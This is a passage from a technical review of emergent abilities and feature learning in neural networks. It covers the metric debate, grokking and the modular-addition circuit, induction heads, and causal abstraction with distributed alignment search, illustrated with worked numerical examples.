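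Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by requiring transformers to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular published one. Schaeffer and colleagues say their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

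### Whether exact success is what matters

One reply to this argument is that people usually care about whole answers. A bank balance with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences. The reply doesn't rebut their argument, which is about why the curve is steep. Their arithmetic even helps someone who cares about whole answers, since token accuracy can give early warning of a rise in the whole-answer score.

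Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument in 2022. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They argued that this improvement didn't explain why scores rose sharply at a particular model size or allow anyone to predict that size. They also pointed out that jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers in which errors could compound. The threshold explanation covers some of these cases, but whether it covers all of them is an empirical question.

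The first step of this argument may be the weakest, because the well-established smooth curves describe the average loss over all kinds of text, and the loss on one task could behave differently. If models learned thousands of separate skills, each suddenly but at a different model size, the average loss would still fall smoothly, just as a city's total electricity use changes gradually even though people switch each lamp on or off. Schaeffer and colleagues call a proposal of this kind by Michaud and colleagues very interesting.

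### Jumps that survive smoother metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks and plotted the scores against loss on the training text instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

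Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, gives it a probability of 0.7 and gives the others 0.1 each. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it instead gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct option. A smooth Brier curve can therefore include a period in which the model learns nothing about the task, which weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' test on LaMDA.

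This rebuts the claim that continuous metrics always remove the threshold, but the rebuttal is narrow. Du and colleagues did not rescore the word problems, where errors can compound over long solutions. The scores also rose gradually past the threshold, so the curves bend there without jumping.

Their other proposal is to use loss in place of size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This accounts for cases such as LLaMA-13B, which outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more text. It doesn't make abilities easier to predict, because someone still has to find the threshold by watching models cross it. A small error in the threshold can also mean a large error in the predicted size. Suppose the loss follows $L(N) = 1.7 + (N_0/N)^{0.2}$, where $N$ is model size and $N_0$ is a constant (the numbers are only illustrative).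 A model reaches a loss of 2.2 when $N = 32N_0$, but it reaches 2.1 only when $N$ is about $98N_0$, three times the size. Loss values also depend on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 for these models is of little use for predicting the abilities of models trained on other data.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous metrics and in internal representations during single training runs. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length, jump at the same time. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism.

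### Two runs of the same size

Most plots of ability against size use a single training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of different random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

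If training runs at the same model size can either succeed or fail, a plot with one run per size can show a sudden jump even though the average score across runs rises gradually. Suppose that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the share of successful runs at five increasing sizes is 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. The average scores are then 0%, 18%, 45%, 72% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size might see 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and another might see the jump one size earlier.

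The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of the last layers 80 times with different seeds, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs again split into two groups, in both accuracy and loss, while the larger model's runs all scored around or above chance. The groups differed mainly in whether a run had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This is a fairly modest ability, and retraining a finished model differs from training one from scratch.

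The result is evidence against both views. The split remained under smooth metrics, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation can't account for it. But the size at which a single run succeeds depends partly on luck, so it is not the size the ability requires. Zhao and colleagues did find an abrupt change in the addition task, where successful runs first appeared at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only well above this minimum.

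Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia models. They trained ten models from scratch at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tested whether each could continue a repeated string. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some smaller runs never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The answer was one token long, so errors could not compound across tokens, yet its probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next.

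To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one. This recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence of a change in how the model works. The saved versions were up to 1,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been gradual within that interval. These models are also tiny compared with those Wei and colleagues plotted.

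### Forecasts made in advance

When Schaeffer and colleagues call improvement predictable, they mean that a smooth curve fits the scores of existing models. That fit doesn't show that the curve can forecast the score of an untested model. This limits their conclusion about predictability but doesn't rebut their account of metrics.

GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and without that change. In hindsight, performance improved with scale, but the people with the most information at the time did not expect scale alone to be enough.

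Owen found in 2024 that training computation predicted aggregate performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a method by Snell and colleagues that trains small models further on a task to predict when larger models will be able to do it without the extra training. The method's predictions extended to about a fourfold increase in scale, much less than the 26-fold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

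The strictest test so far predicted when an ability appears during training, rather than at what model size. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, and tried to predict when each would become able to continue a repeated sequence. An attention head that looks at the previous token forms before this ability, and when it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The predictions came a median of 975 steps ahead, about 15% of training. Howe recorded each prediction before the data to test it existed, and reported the four cases in which results met a stopping condition fixed in advance.

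So an abrupt ability can be predictable, contrary to what the 2022 definition suggests. But Howe's method works only with a known precursor and a training run already under way. GPT-3's developers could not have used it to predict what a model three times as large could do.

### The effect of training for reasoning

Several of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed depend on how people use or further train a model. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to require 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

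Berti and colleagues treat large reasoning models as a separate class. Developers train these models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them search for a solution before answering. Neither step changes the number of parameters or the loss reached in the original training, the two quantities usually plotted on the horizontal axis.

We can use the table of ten-token answers to estimate roughly how much this could matter by treating each token as a step in a solution. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35% of ten-step problems. If further training lets it catch and correct half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 95% of the time and solves 60%. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore produce a large gain in complete solutions without any change in the model's size. A forecast for such a model needs to include the further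 training and the time allowed for answering, as well as the size. The calculation doesn't show whether reliability itself improves smoothly during that training.

### Which emergence each side defends

Wei and colleagues cite Anderson's "More is different", but their definition compares a small model with a large one rather than a whole with its parts. They mostly defend historical emergence, where nobody could have predicted the ability from what smaller models did. Du and colleagues defend the same kind of emergence but use loss instead of size, and Zhao and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a changing probability of success.

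Schaeffer and colleagues deny that the changes are sharp and unpredictable. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer went further, saying that there is no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". Their experiments don't test that claim. A network that gradually learns to add numbers still has an ability that none of its neurons has, and that ability is emergent in McKenzie's sense of novelty.

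Others attribute the abilities to in-context learning, a model's use of the examples in its prompt. Havlík reports that Lu and colleagues therefore consider them not truly emergent. But attributing an ability to in-context learning doesn't settle whether the ability appeared suddenly, or explain why in-context learning improved.

The dispute matters little to Krakauer and colleagues, who look for a simpler description with its own variables, rather than a jump, as the test for emergence. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. To apply the standard to three-digit addition, a researcher would need to find a small set of internal variables that carries out the addition, change them and check that the answers change accordingly. Berti and colleagues say no one has tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's later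 list in this way.

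## How features form during training

To learn how a network acquires its features, researchers have to follow it through training, because comparing finished models of different sizes does not show this. Learning theorists measure how the network's treatment of its inputs changes, and interpretability researchers examine the internal workings of copies saved during training.

### Feature learning as a change in the kernel

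When gradient descent corrects a network on one example, its outputs on other examples change too. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ affect each other in this way. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ and a single output,

$$K(x, x'; \theta) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ lists how sensitive the output for $x$ is to each weight. If the output for $x'$ is too low by $e$, a small training step of size $\eta$ raises the output for $x$ by about $\eta\, e\, K(x, x')$.

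A tiny network receives the colour $c$ and shape $s$ of an object and outputs $a(w_1 c + w_2 s)$. With $x = (c, s)$, its kernel is $(w \cdot x)(w \cdot x') + a^2\, x \cdot x'$. If all three weights start at 0.1, the kernel between a red egg, (1, 1), and a red cube, (1, −1), is 0, as is the kernel between a red egg and a blue egg, (−1, 1). Training the network to output 1 for red and −1 for blue brings the weights to about $a = 1$ and $w = (1, 0)$. The kernel is now about 1 for the red egg and red cube, and about −1 for the red egg and blue egg. Correcting the network on a red egg therefore moves its output for every red object in the same direction. Theorists call this change in the kernel "feature learning".

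The kernel does not always change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant throughout training if the network's layers are infinitely wide and its weights are scaled in a certain way. The network then learns only how to combine the sensitivities it had at the start. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this regime lazy training and attributed it to the scale of a network's output rather than its width. If the output is multiplied by a large factor, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the sensitivities hardly change. In one experiment, they trained networks on data generated by three neurons. A network with small initial weights recovered those neurons, while one with large initial weights fitted the training data but did worse on new data. Image classifiers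 also did worse in the lazy regime, so Chizat and colleagues doubt that it explains the successes of deep learning.

This definition of feature learning is precise, but it leaves out what the network has learned and whether those features are useful. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. The amount of change in the kernel did not distinguish the two networks, although a network can only memorise shuffled labels. On an artificial task, the kernel did change more with true labels, but rescaling the network's output removed this difference and left the error on new data largely the same. They conclude that the change in the kernel measures the strength of feature learning, not the quality of the features. To measure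 quality, they compare the network's error on new data with that of a model that keeps the initial kernel.

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed kernel rules out learned features. Jacot and colleagues noted that in very wide networks each hidden activation changes very little, but the changes add up across neurons and let the lower layers learn. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a way to define features that evolve during training even in the lazy regime. So a constant kernel shows that one measure of similarity stayed the same, but other things inside the network may have changed.

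### A late jump in test accuracy

The kernel does not show which features a network has learned, but researchers have worked them out in detail for one small task. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which results wrap round like hours on a clock. The transformers received each number as an unrelated symbol and trained on only some of the possible equations. In the best-known example, division modulo 97, the transformer answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on equations it had not seen. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

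The delay depends on the amount of training data. For another operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held about a quarter of the possible equations, cutting that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more or less together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

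The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ a whole number, it represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines these into the position of the sum, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

On a clock with 12 hours, for example, 4 lies at 120 degrees and 11 at 330 degrees. The formulas give a cosine of $(-0.5)(0.87) - (0.87)(-0.5) = 0$ and a sine of $(0.87)(0.87) + (-0.5)(-0.5) = 1$. That is the point at 90 degrees, or 3, which equals $4 + 11 - 12$.

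The network scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

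The features are ten directions in the space of the layer's 512 neurons, one for the cosine and one for the sine of $a+b$ at each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the activations' components along these directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed those components instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. The evidence that the layer uses these sines and cosines is unusually strong, although researchers took longer to explain how it multiplies them.

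### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the final features, so they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and have a causal link to it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea of progress measures to earlier work by Barak and colleagues. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the network's output, so it measures how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can do by memorising.

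| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network kept getting the training pairs right and most others wrong, while internally it was gradually replacing memorised answers with the general method. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Weight decay favours the general method because that method needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

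A simple calculation shows why the test score could lag behind. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the general method puts the right answer 4 points ahead of every other, while the memorising part adds an arbitrary amount between 0 and 10 to each answer. The right answer will often lose. These amounts fall as weight decay shrinks the memorising part. Once they are all below 4, the right answer always wins, without either part having to change suddenly.

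Weight decay may not be the only cause of late generalisation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without it or a similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' division example used no weight decay. Barez and colleagues describe a broader account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. This account correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has generalised can return to memorising if trained further on too little data, and a network can generalise late but only partly.

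However, the progress measures explain the jump only after it has happened, so they don't give the early warning that some people hope for. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track, and they say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Their measures also apply only to this task.

### Features acquired one at a time

A theory of training should say in advance which features will form, and in what order. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer one for networks with two layers of weights that start very small. The loss of such networks often falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. The theory divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the output, and active ones. It proceeds as follows:

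1. All neurons start dormant. The residual $r(x)$, the difference between the right answer and the active neurons' combined output, is therefore the whole answer.
2. Each dormant neuron $i$ has a utility, $U_i = \mathbb{E}_x[f_i(x) \cdot r(x)]$, where $f_i(x)$ is its output. Utility is high when the output matches what the network still gets wrong. Training turns the neuron's weights towards the direction with the highest utility, and more slowly makes them larger.
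3. The first neuron whose weights reach a threshold size becomes active, and the loss drops.
4. The active neurons adjust together until they can't reduce the loss any further. This gives a new residual, and the remaining dormant neurons start again from step 2.

The drops look sudden because a neuron's weights grow faster as they get larger. In the simplest case, their size grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the neuron's utility. Suppose the size starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% per step, and the neuron's effect on the output is the square of the size. The size takes about 694 steps to reach 1. Halfway through those steps, the effect is only about 0.001. It reaches 0.15 after 600 steps and about 1 after 694. Nearly all of the visible change comes at the end, even though the percentage growth rate is constant.

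Kunin and colleagues applied the theory to a network that learns modular addition with neurons that square their input. The network represents the number $a$ by a fixed list of numbers, the template, shifted by $a$ places, and must output the template shifted by $a+b$ places. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the theory predicts that the network learns these waves one at a time, starting with the largest. The highest utility a neuron can reach is proportional to the cube of the wave's size. Once the active neurons reproduce that wave, it disappears from the residual and the network learns the next largest.

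They tested this with a template of 20 numbers made of three waves, whose sizes were 10, 5 and 2.5. By their formula, the loss should start at 6.56 and fall to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. The network learned the waves from largest to smallest, and training closely followed the predicted course.

This explains how sine and cosine features can form in a network without being built in, but it doesn't explain grokking. Kunin and colleagues trained on every possible pair, so there were no unseen pairs on which accuracy could jump. It also doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network learned its particular five frequencies. That network received each number as a separate symbol, which corresponds to a template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. All the waves in such a template are the same size, so the rule doesn't predict the order in which the network learns them.

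Kunin and colleagues have proved that the theory matches real training for only one very simple kind of network. For modular addition, they assumed that neurons with the same frequency become active together. They also note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps. A smooth curve could still consist of many small steps at different times, but that is a conjecture.

### Induction heads

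The best-known case in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If a document mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms", an induction head attends to the word that followed "Ms" before and makes "Okafor" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's probability. In small models this takes two heads. One, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the next position. The induction head then uses this information to find the position that follows an earlier "Ms".

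Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its average loss on the 50th token of a text from its average loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this score improved sharply during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a bump. When the researchers changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also happened at that time. In small models, deleting the heads removed much of the benefit of context.

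Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. They describe their evidence for this as only correlational. Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together early in training because they share a cause, and many other components of large models could also use context.

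*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied how induction heads form by training small transformers to label items using labels given earlier in the prompt. The loss dropped suddenly just as the induction heads formed. Before that, heads in the first layer had helped to lower the loss directly, but by the end of training, removing their direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. This resembles the modular addition network, where an early solution also gives way to a better one.

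Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how long an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, 3 of which account for the induction head in their experiments. The formation time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context should roughly quadruple it. The previous-token head that Howe used as an early warning is the first of the two heads in the induction circuit.

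### What appears suddenly

In these cases, "sudden" could describe the feature, its effect on the network's answers or the score. The score is the least reliable guide to the features. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found late jumps in the score for linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The kernel of such a model never changes, because the output's sensitivity to each weight is just the matching input, so a late jump doesn't show that a feature has formed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced grokking on images, text and molecules and removed it from arithmetic. They relate grokking to the overall size of the weights.

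How sudden generalisation looks also depends on the time axis. In Power and colleagues' division example, the network showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and reached nearly perfect accuracy close to step 1,000,000. The rise looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis, but it took up most of the run.

Whether a feature builds up before performance improves differs between cases. The sine and cosine features of the modular addition network built up over thousands of epochs before accuracy changed. In Kunin and colleagues' networks, a neuron can point in the right direction long before its weights are large enough to matter, so whether the feature already exists depends on whether a feature has to be used to count as one. There is less evidence of a long hidden build-up for induction heads. The head and the improvement appear at about the same time, although one part the head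 needs forms earlier, and researchers usually have only widely spaced saved versions of the model to compare.

Features often emerge in the sense that nobody designed them, but this alone doesn't make their appearance abrupt or unpredictable. Kunin and colleagues can calculate the order of the waves from a formula, without running the training, so that order isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. The modular addition network has a good claim to emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, because ten variables replace 512 neurons and predict its answers at least as well. The claim became true gradually, since halfway through circuit formation the ten variables would have missed the memorised answers that the network still relied on.

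## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Nanda and colleagues explained how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 by describing an algorithm that places the numbers on circles and combines their angles. A table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answers, so to be true, the explanation must also be right about the steps between input and output. It isn't obvious what this means when the steps involve angles and the network has only neurons.

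David Chalmers argued in 1996 that a physical system implements a computation if it divides into parts whose causal relations match the structure of the computation. Geiger and colleagues use the mathematics of causal models to work out what such a match requires.

### A small algorithm as a causal model

Their main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. An animal sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the animal has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not been shown to. Some researchers argued that neural networks could not learn such tasks in a way that extends to new objects.

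In the simplest version, every object is a 0 or a 1. The input (1, 0, 0, 1) gets the answer "yes", because both pairs contain different objects, and (1, 1, 0, 1) gets "no". A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. $A_1$ to $A_4$ are the four objects, and $C$ is the answer, where 1 means "yes".

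These equations form a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. To run the model, we start with the inputs and compute the rest in order. For (1, 1, 0, 1), the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If we set $B_1$ to 0 and keep the input (1, 1, 0, 1), then $B_1$ no longer depends on the left pair. $B_2$ is also 0, so $C$ becomes 1. This is the output the algorithm would give if it had classified the left pair as different.

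A neural network is a causal model too, with one variable for each neuron and the neuron's formula as that variable's rule. Asking whether the network implements the algorithm therefore means comparing two causal models, one much larger than the other.

### Causal abstraction

The comparison needs two translations. The function $\tau$ turns the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables, and the function $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues require that

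$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network (the low-level model), $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm (the high-level model), and the subscript marks the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If both sides always agree, the algorithm gives correct predictions about what would happen if someone changed the network's internal states.

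Setting the inputs is also an intervention, so the condition requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers. A table of answers meets that requirement, but it has no intermediate variables on which to test the rest of the condition.

In the simplest case, which Geiger and colleagues call constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and a separate function for each group translates its neurons' values into a value of the variable. Some neurons may belong to no group.

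### An exact case, worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which the condition holds. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. The neurons of layer 1 are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

If the left pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. The same holds for $h_3$ and $h_4$ and the right pair. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, so that $p$ is 1 when the left pair differs and $q$ is 1 when the right pair differs. The neurons of layer 2 compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output is

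$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q\big).$$

The answer is "yes" if $y$ is 0 and "no" if it is positive.

To match the algorithm to the network, we assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, assign $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$, and leave layer 2 unmatched. $B_1$ is 1 if its two neurons have equal values. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), layer 1 is (0, 0, 0, 1), so $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, and the network's answer is "no". On any source input whose left pair is (1, 0), $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. We copy these two values into the base run, which is an interchange intervention, and layer 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). Then $p$ and $q$ are both 1, the sum inside the ReLU is $-1.98$, and $y = 0$. The network's answer is now "yes", the same as the algorithm's when we set $B_1$ to 0.

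The output depends only on $p$ and $q$, so four cases cover all sixteen inputs and every way of swapping in a pair's neurons from another input:

| Left pair | Right pair | Sum inside the ReLU | Answer | Sum with +0.99 | Answer with +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Match | Differ | 0.01 | No | 1.99 | No |
| Differ | Match | 0.01 | No | 1.99 | No |
| Differ | Differ | −1.98 | Yes | 1.98 | No |

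The last two columns show why both weights of 0.99 must be negative. With positive weights, the network would output "no" whenever either pair differed, and the intervention above would not have changed its output. The larger hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues simplified to make theirs, also subtracts these terms.

The match holds only for states that the network can reach on real inputs. Suppose all four inputs are 0 and we set both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 5. The two values are equal, so our translation maps them to a matching left pair, and the algorithm outputs "yes". But $p$ is 10, so $y = 10 - 9.9 = 0.1$ and the network's output is "no". No input makes both neurons positive. Constructive abstraction avoids such cases by leaving the translation undefined for states that do not occur.

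*Causal Abstraction* shows that any translation of this kind consists of three operations. In the example, we ignore layer 2, combine $h_1$ and $h_2$ into one variable, and treat the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "differ". The last operation is like treating crimson and scarlet as red in an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red will peck at a crimson target, but saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

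Not every simplification works. We could instead merge (0, 1) with (0, 0) to get a variable for whether the left pair's first object is larger. When the right pair matches, the network outputs "yes" in state (0, 0) and "no" in state (0, 1). No rule based on the merged variable could be correct in both states, so that variable can't belong to an algorithm that the network implements.

### Changing the variables first

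The hand-built network has its two comparisons in separate neurons because its designers put them there. Training doesn't favour this arrangement, and trained networks usually spread each piece of information over many neurons.

The tiny network described earlier, whose hidden units took the values −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), shows the difficulty. It checks whether both inputs are 1, using

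$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. Its answers are right for all four inputs. Suppose the high-level model has one variable for each input and combines them with "and", and we match the variable for $x_1$ to $h_1$. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's value for $x_1$ should make the answer "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so the total is $-0.26$ and the answer is still "false".

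The match to $h_1$ failed because the hidden layer holds the two inputs separately along directions tilted by 20 degrees from the neuron axes. A state's position along (0.94, 0.34) is exactly $x_1$, and its position along (−0.34, 0.94) is exactly $x_2$. If we swap the position along (0.94, 0.34) and leave the other alone, the hidden state moves from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 0.08, and the answer is "true".

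Geiger and colleagues call such a change of axes a translation. A translation can be any reversible function that re-describes the network's states in new variables. They say a network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. What counts as implementation therefore depends on which translations we allow, for example only rotations or any reversible function.

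### Learning the alignment

For a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody can guess the right axes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation by gradient descent:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each of its intermediate variables.
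2. They draw pairs of base and source inputs and use the algorithm to work out the answer it would give if one variable took its value from the source.
3. They make the corresponding change in the network. If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, the new state is

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top P R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

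4. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the network's answers move closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. The score is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

The researcher still has to guess how many dimensions a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this guess with a learned mask that sets the number for each variable. The paper uses the method to study the language model Alpaca, including how it judges whether a price lies between two numbers.

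The experiments on the equality task used networks with three hidden layers. Every object was a random vector, and the networks answered perfectly even for vectors they had not seen in training. The researchers compared three algorithms that all solve the task, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. The first computes both matches, as in the equations above. The second computes only the left match as an intermediate step and leaves the rest to the end. The third stores only the identity of the leftmost object. The table gives scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspaces tried. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.50.

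| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left match only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
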